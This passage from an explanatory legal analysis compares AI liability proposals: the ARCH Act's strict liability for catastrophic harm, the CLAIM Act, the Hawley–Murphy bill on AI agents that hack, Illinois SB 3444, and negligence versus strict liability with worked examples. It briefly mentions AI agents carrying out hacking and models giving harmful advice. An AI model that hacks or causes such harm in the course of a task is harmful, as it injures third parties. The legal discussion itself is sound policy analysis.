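- the deaths of 100 or more people
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, with no minimum size
- more than $1 billion in property damage over twelve months

Unlike SB 53, the ARCH Act does not require the harm to come from a single incident or any particular kind of conduct. Deaths in separate events count together if they happen within twelve months and involve models from the same developer. If 100 of a company's 200 million users, or one in two million, died in unrelated accidents in one year after following bad advice from its models, the bill would treat those deaths together as a catastrophe.

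Adding up harm from separate incidents makes the comparison with box cutters much stronger. Americans kill well over a thousand people a year with knives, and a similar rule for knives could classify a large manufacturer's yearly sales as a catastrophe. SB 53 avoids this problem by requiring that the harm come from a single incident.

The bill defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, a number the bill puts in brackets so that a state can change it. The company must also develop, maintain or control a frontier model, meaning one that can do at least two kinds of intellectual work, such as language and planning, and can cause catastrophic harm. The bill has no revenue threshold, so it would cover a well-funded new company with no sales, while SB 53 exempts such a company from most of its requirements.

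The computation threshold applies to the company's past training, not to each of its models. A company that had once trained a very large model would therefore be liable for a small, dangerous one too, while a company that had trained only small models would owe nothing under the bill for releasing an identical one. The capability condition would rarely help a developer in court, because a model that has caused a catastrophe was evidently capable of it.

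A developer that publishes a model's weights would be strictly liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe that the model, or anything people derived from it, caused within five years of publication. It is unclear whether this clause replaces the bill's general rule, which has no time limit and does not require the harm to be foreseeable. A developer would argue that it does, because the five-year limit would otherwise have no effect.

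The institute has also drafted a companion bill, Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026). It would declare frontier models to be products and their developers manufacturers, and so answer by statute one of the questions that the court in *Garcia* left partly open.

### Library facts under two bills

The ARCH Act has no exclusion for information that people could get elsewhere. Suppose a man plans to release a poisonous industrial gas in a crowded hall. He asks a frontier model how the gas affects people and whether it is heavier than air. The model gives him only these facts, which are also in an encyclopaedia at his public library. He then steals a cylinder of the gas from a factory and kills 120 people with it.

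The death toll meets the ARCH Act's threshold, and the developer's safeguards are no defence. The case would depend on whether the model "caused" the deaths. Under the but-for test, the families would have to show that the killer would not have killed these people without the model, which would be hard because he could easily have consulted the encyclopaedia instead. The developer would probably win, but it might first have to go through a trial about what the killer would otherwise have done, and his use of the model could sway a jury.

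The ARCH Act also excludes people whose contribution was so remote that "no reasonable factfinder" could call it a proximate cause. This sets a low bar for the families, because the developer stays in the case if reasonable jurors could disagree about the model's contribution.

Under a bill with SB 53's exclusion for public information, the developer would only need to show that the encyclopaedia contained the same information. The harm from the model's answers would then not count, and nobody would have to guess what the man would have done without them. The families could still sue the factory if it had stored the cylinder carelessly.

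If the model had also spent weeks helping him with problems that would otherwise have stopped him, and no public source offered similar help, the exclusion would not apply and the developer would pay under either bill. The exclusion costs victims money only where public sources would have helped the killer about as much.

Developers might search obscure publications for anything resembling a model's answer. Legislators could limit this by adding SB 1047's ordinary-person test and requiring the developer to prove that its source passes. Without any exclusion, the library objection is stronger against the ARCH Act than against SB 1047 or SB 53, because a developer cannot avoid liability under the ARCH Act by showing that it took reasonable care.

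### Which activities are abnormally dangerous

The ARCH Act declares the development, training and release of frontier models to be an abnormally dangerous activity. Without such a statute, a court would have to decide the question itself, usually with the help of six factors from the Restatement (Second) of Torts:

1. whether the activity carries a high degree of risk
2. whether the resulting harm is likely to be great
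3. whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk
4. whether the activity is a matter of common usage
5. whether it suits the place where it happens
6. whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community

Courts weigh the factors together. The newer Restatement (Third) reduces them to two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

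Driving shows why common usage matters. It kills many people even when drivers are careful, but courts apply negligence because most adults drive and each driver imposes roughly the same risk on others as they impose on him. Blasting rock with dynamite differs because few people do it, and their neighbours bear the risk without imposing a similar one in return.

The condition about care decided *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid*, a 1990 federal appeals case. A tank car leaked a toxic, flammable chemical in a railway yard near Chicago, and the cleanup cost nearly $1 million. Judge Richard Posner refused to impose strict liability on the manufacturer that had shipped the chemical. He reasoned that somebody had probably maintained or inspected the car carelessly, and that negligence law could deal with that. He added that a manufacturer does not carry on an abnormally dangerous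 activity merely because its product becomes dangerous after leaving its premises.

Running a library plainly fails the test, because libraries are common and valuable, and the risk from any one of them is tiny. Selling box cutters also fails. The third factor counts against the seller, because no amount of care will stop every customer from cutting someone. But a box cutter seldom does great harm, and people use them everywhere.

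Frontier AI is harder to judge. The possible harm is great, but the size of the risk from any one model is uncertain, and so is how much a developer could reduce it by taking care. By Posner's reasoning, the attack on Hugging Face may be an argument for negligence rather than strict liability, because better isolation and monitoring might have prevented it. The case for strict liability is stronger where a developer does everything reasonable and a serious danger remains.

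Common usage is also open to dispute. Only a few companies train frontier models, but huge numbers of people use them. The Restatement (Third) treats power lines as common even though one company may run them all, because they are everywhere and most people benefit from them. A developer could make the same argument about chatbots. The ARCH Act's findings omit common usage and value to the community. They refer instead to the small number of companies that profit from the activity, which is not one of the six factors.

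A court can apply strict liability even when somebody else deliberately caused the harm. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund*, thieves blew up a store of explosives near Anchorage to hide an earlier theft, damaging buildings up to two miles away. Alaska's highest court held in 1978 that the owners were strictly liable. If a court found that storing a frontier model was similarly dangerous, the case would help people sue the developer when someone harmed them using stolen weights. It would help less when a paying customer used the model to commit a crime, because the explosives went off where their owners had chosen to store them.

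A legislature can impose strict liability by statute without following the common-law test. But the ARCH Act's supporters can't rely on the test alone to show that their bill treats like cases alike.

### Bills in Congress and Illinois

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to make AI companies liable for hacking by agents. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports that they have introduced a bill that includes criminal liability. According to Roll Call, Hawley's plan covers companies that recklessly design an agent and users who recklessly deploy one. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so it is harder to prove than negligence. Stanciuc, however, says the bill would make developers liable if they fail to set reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills. That sounds more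 like negligence, and the difference could decide many cases.

On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). As Stanciuc describes it, a developer would be responsible even if it had taken reasonable care. Both federal proposals focus mainly on agents rather than on people who get dangerous information from a chatbot.

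In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of a broader AI law would give developers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm to users. This is closer to negligence, but most people an attacker hurts are not users of the model he consulted. Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal have also proposed a Department of Energy programme to test advanced AI.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026) would exempt a frontier developer from liability for critical harms if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and has published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer can also qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements or making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). SB 3444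 is separate from SB 315, the disclosure law that the governor signed in July.

| Proposal | Fault a victim must show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | None, if the harm is catastrophic | Model bill, July 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | None, if an agent did the harm | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Recklessness, in Hawley's account | Senate bill, autumn 2026 |
| Blackburn draft | Lack of reasonable care | Discussion draft |
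| Illinois SB 3444 | Intent or recklessness, if the harm is critical and the developer has published its safety documents | Introduced February 2026 |

The Illinois shield covers critical harms, which include the death or serious injury of 100 or more people and also include property damage of at least $1 billion. Oddly, a careless developer whose model seriously injured 99 people could still face negligence suits, but the shield would apply if the model injured one more. The ARCH Act also has a threshold of 100, for deaths, but there the developer's liability becomes stricter.

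SB 3444 would take away the negligence claim when a developer publishes a safety protocol and then follows it carelessly. A legislature might still have reasons to limit liability for enormous losses, since a single judgment could bankrupt a company and fear of one could discourage useful research.

### Negligence or strict liability

Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, rejects both immunity for developers and a general rule of strict liability for misuse. The ARCH Act is narrower than that rule. It would not cover his example of a novice who uses AI to hack a crypto wallet, because the loss would almost certainly be too small. But it could cover another of his examples, in which AI makes e-mail more efficient. If criminals used the improved e-mail to spread malware that disrupted a power grid, the developer could be liable for having improved e-mail.

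A few invented figures show how the two rules differ. Suppose a model creates a 0.3 percent chance each year of a $20 billion catastrophe. A safeguard that costs $5 million a year would cut the chance to 0.2 percent, reducing the expected loss by $20 million a year (0.001 × $20 billion). Under a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents, so a developer that skipped this safeguard would be negligent.

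Strict liability would also lead a sensible developer to adopt it, because spending $5 million would reduce the developer's expected damages by $20 million. The rules differ in who bears the remaining risk, an expected loss of 0.002 × $20 billion = $40 million a year. The public bears it under negligence, and the developer bears it under strict liability.

The same model illustrates Ramakrishnan's worry about benefits the developer does not collect. Suppose the model is worth $300 million a year to the public, including the developer, but earns the developer only $30 million before these costs. The developer would expect to lose $15 million a year under strict liability and would withdraw the model, even though it does far more good than harm. The developer would keep the model available under negligence.

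Supporters of strict liability can suppose instead that the model's total benefit is only $35 million. The safeguard and the remaining risk would then together cost more than the model was worth, but a careful developer would still earn $25 million under negligence, so it would keep selling the model. Courts deciding negligence cases rarely consider whether a company should carry on an activity at all. How often each problem would arise depends on the size of the benefits and risks.

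The institute's point about evidence is a serious objection to negligence, but remedies short of strict liability exist. Courts can order a company to hand over internal documents. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 agent transcripts, which shows that outsiders can investigate an incident if they get the records. A legislature could require developers to keep such records and presume negligence when they are missing. If the whole industry takes too little care, a court can still find a company negligent for doing what its rivals do, as Hand held in a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios.

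Neither rule does much about losses that no company could pay, and the ARCH Act doesn't require developers to carry insurance. For nuclear power, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined compulsory insurance with a cap on liability. Weil has proposed letting courts award punitive damages in cases where the harm was smaller but could easily have been much worse, so that a developer pays for the risk before a catastrophe makes it insolvent.

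Strict liability would affect open-weight models most. A company that sells access to a model can raise its price to cover the expected damages, or withdraw the model if the danger grows. A company that publishes the weights can do neither. If the yearly chance of a $10 billion catastrophe is 0.1 percent, the expected damages over the ARCH Act's five years are about 5 × 0.001 × $10 billion = $50 million. A company that gives the weights away may have no income from them to cover that amount, even if universities and small businesses gain several times as much from using the model.

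If the model did create such a risk, its victims could fairly ask why they should bear the harm so that everyone else can have free software. But the ARCH Act would not let a developer defend itself by showing that it had tested the weights thoroughly and found little danger. Under negligence, those tests would be its best defence, and a developer that published weights without testing them would have a much weaker case. The Act would also do little about an equally dangerous model from a foreign company that ignored American judgments.
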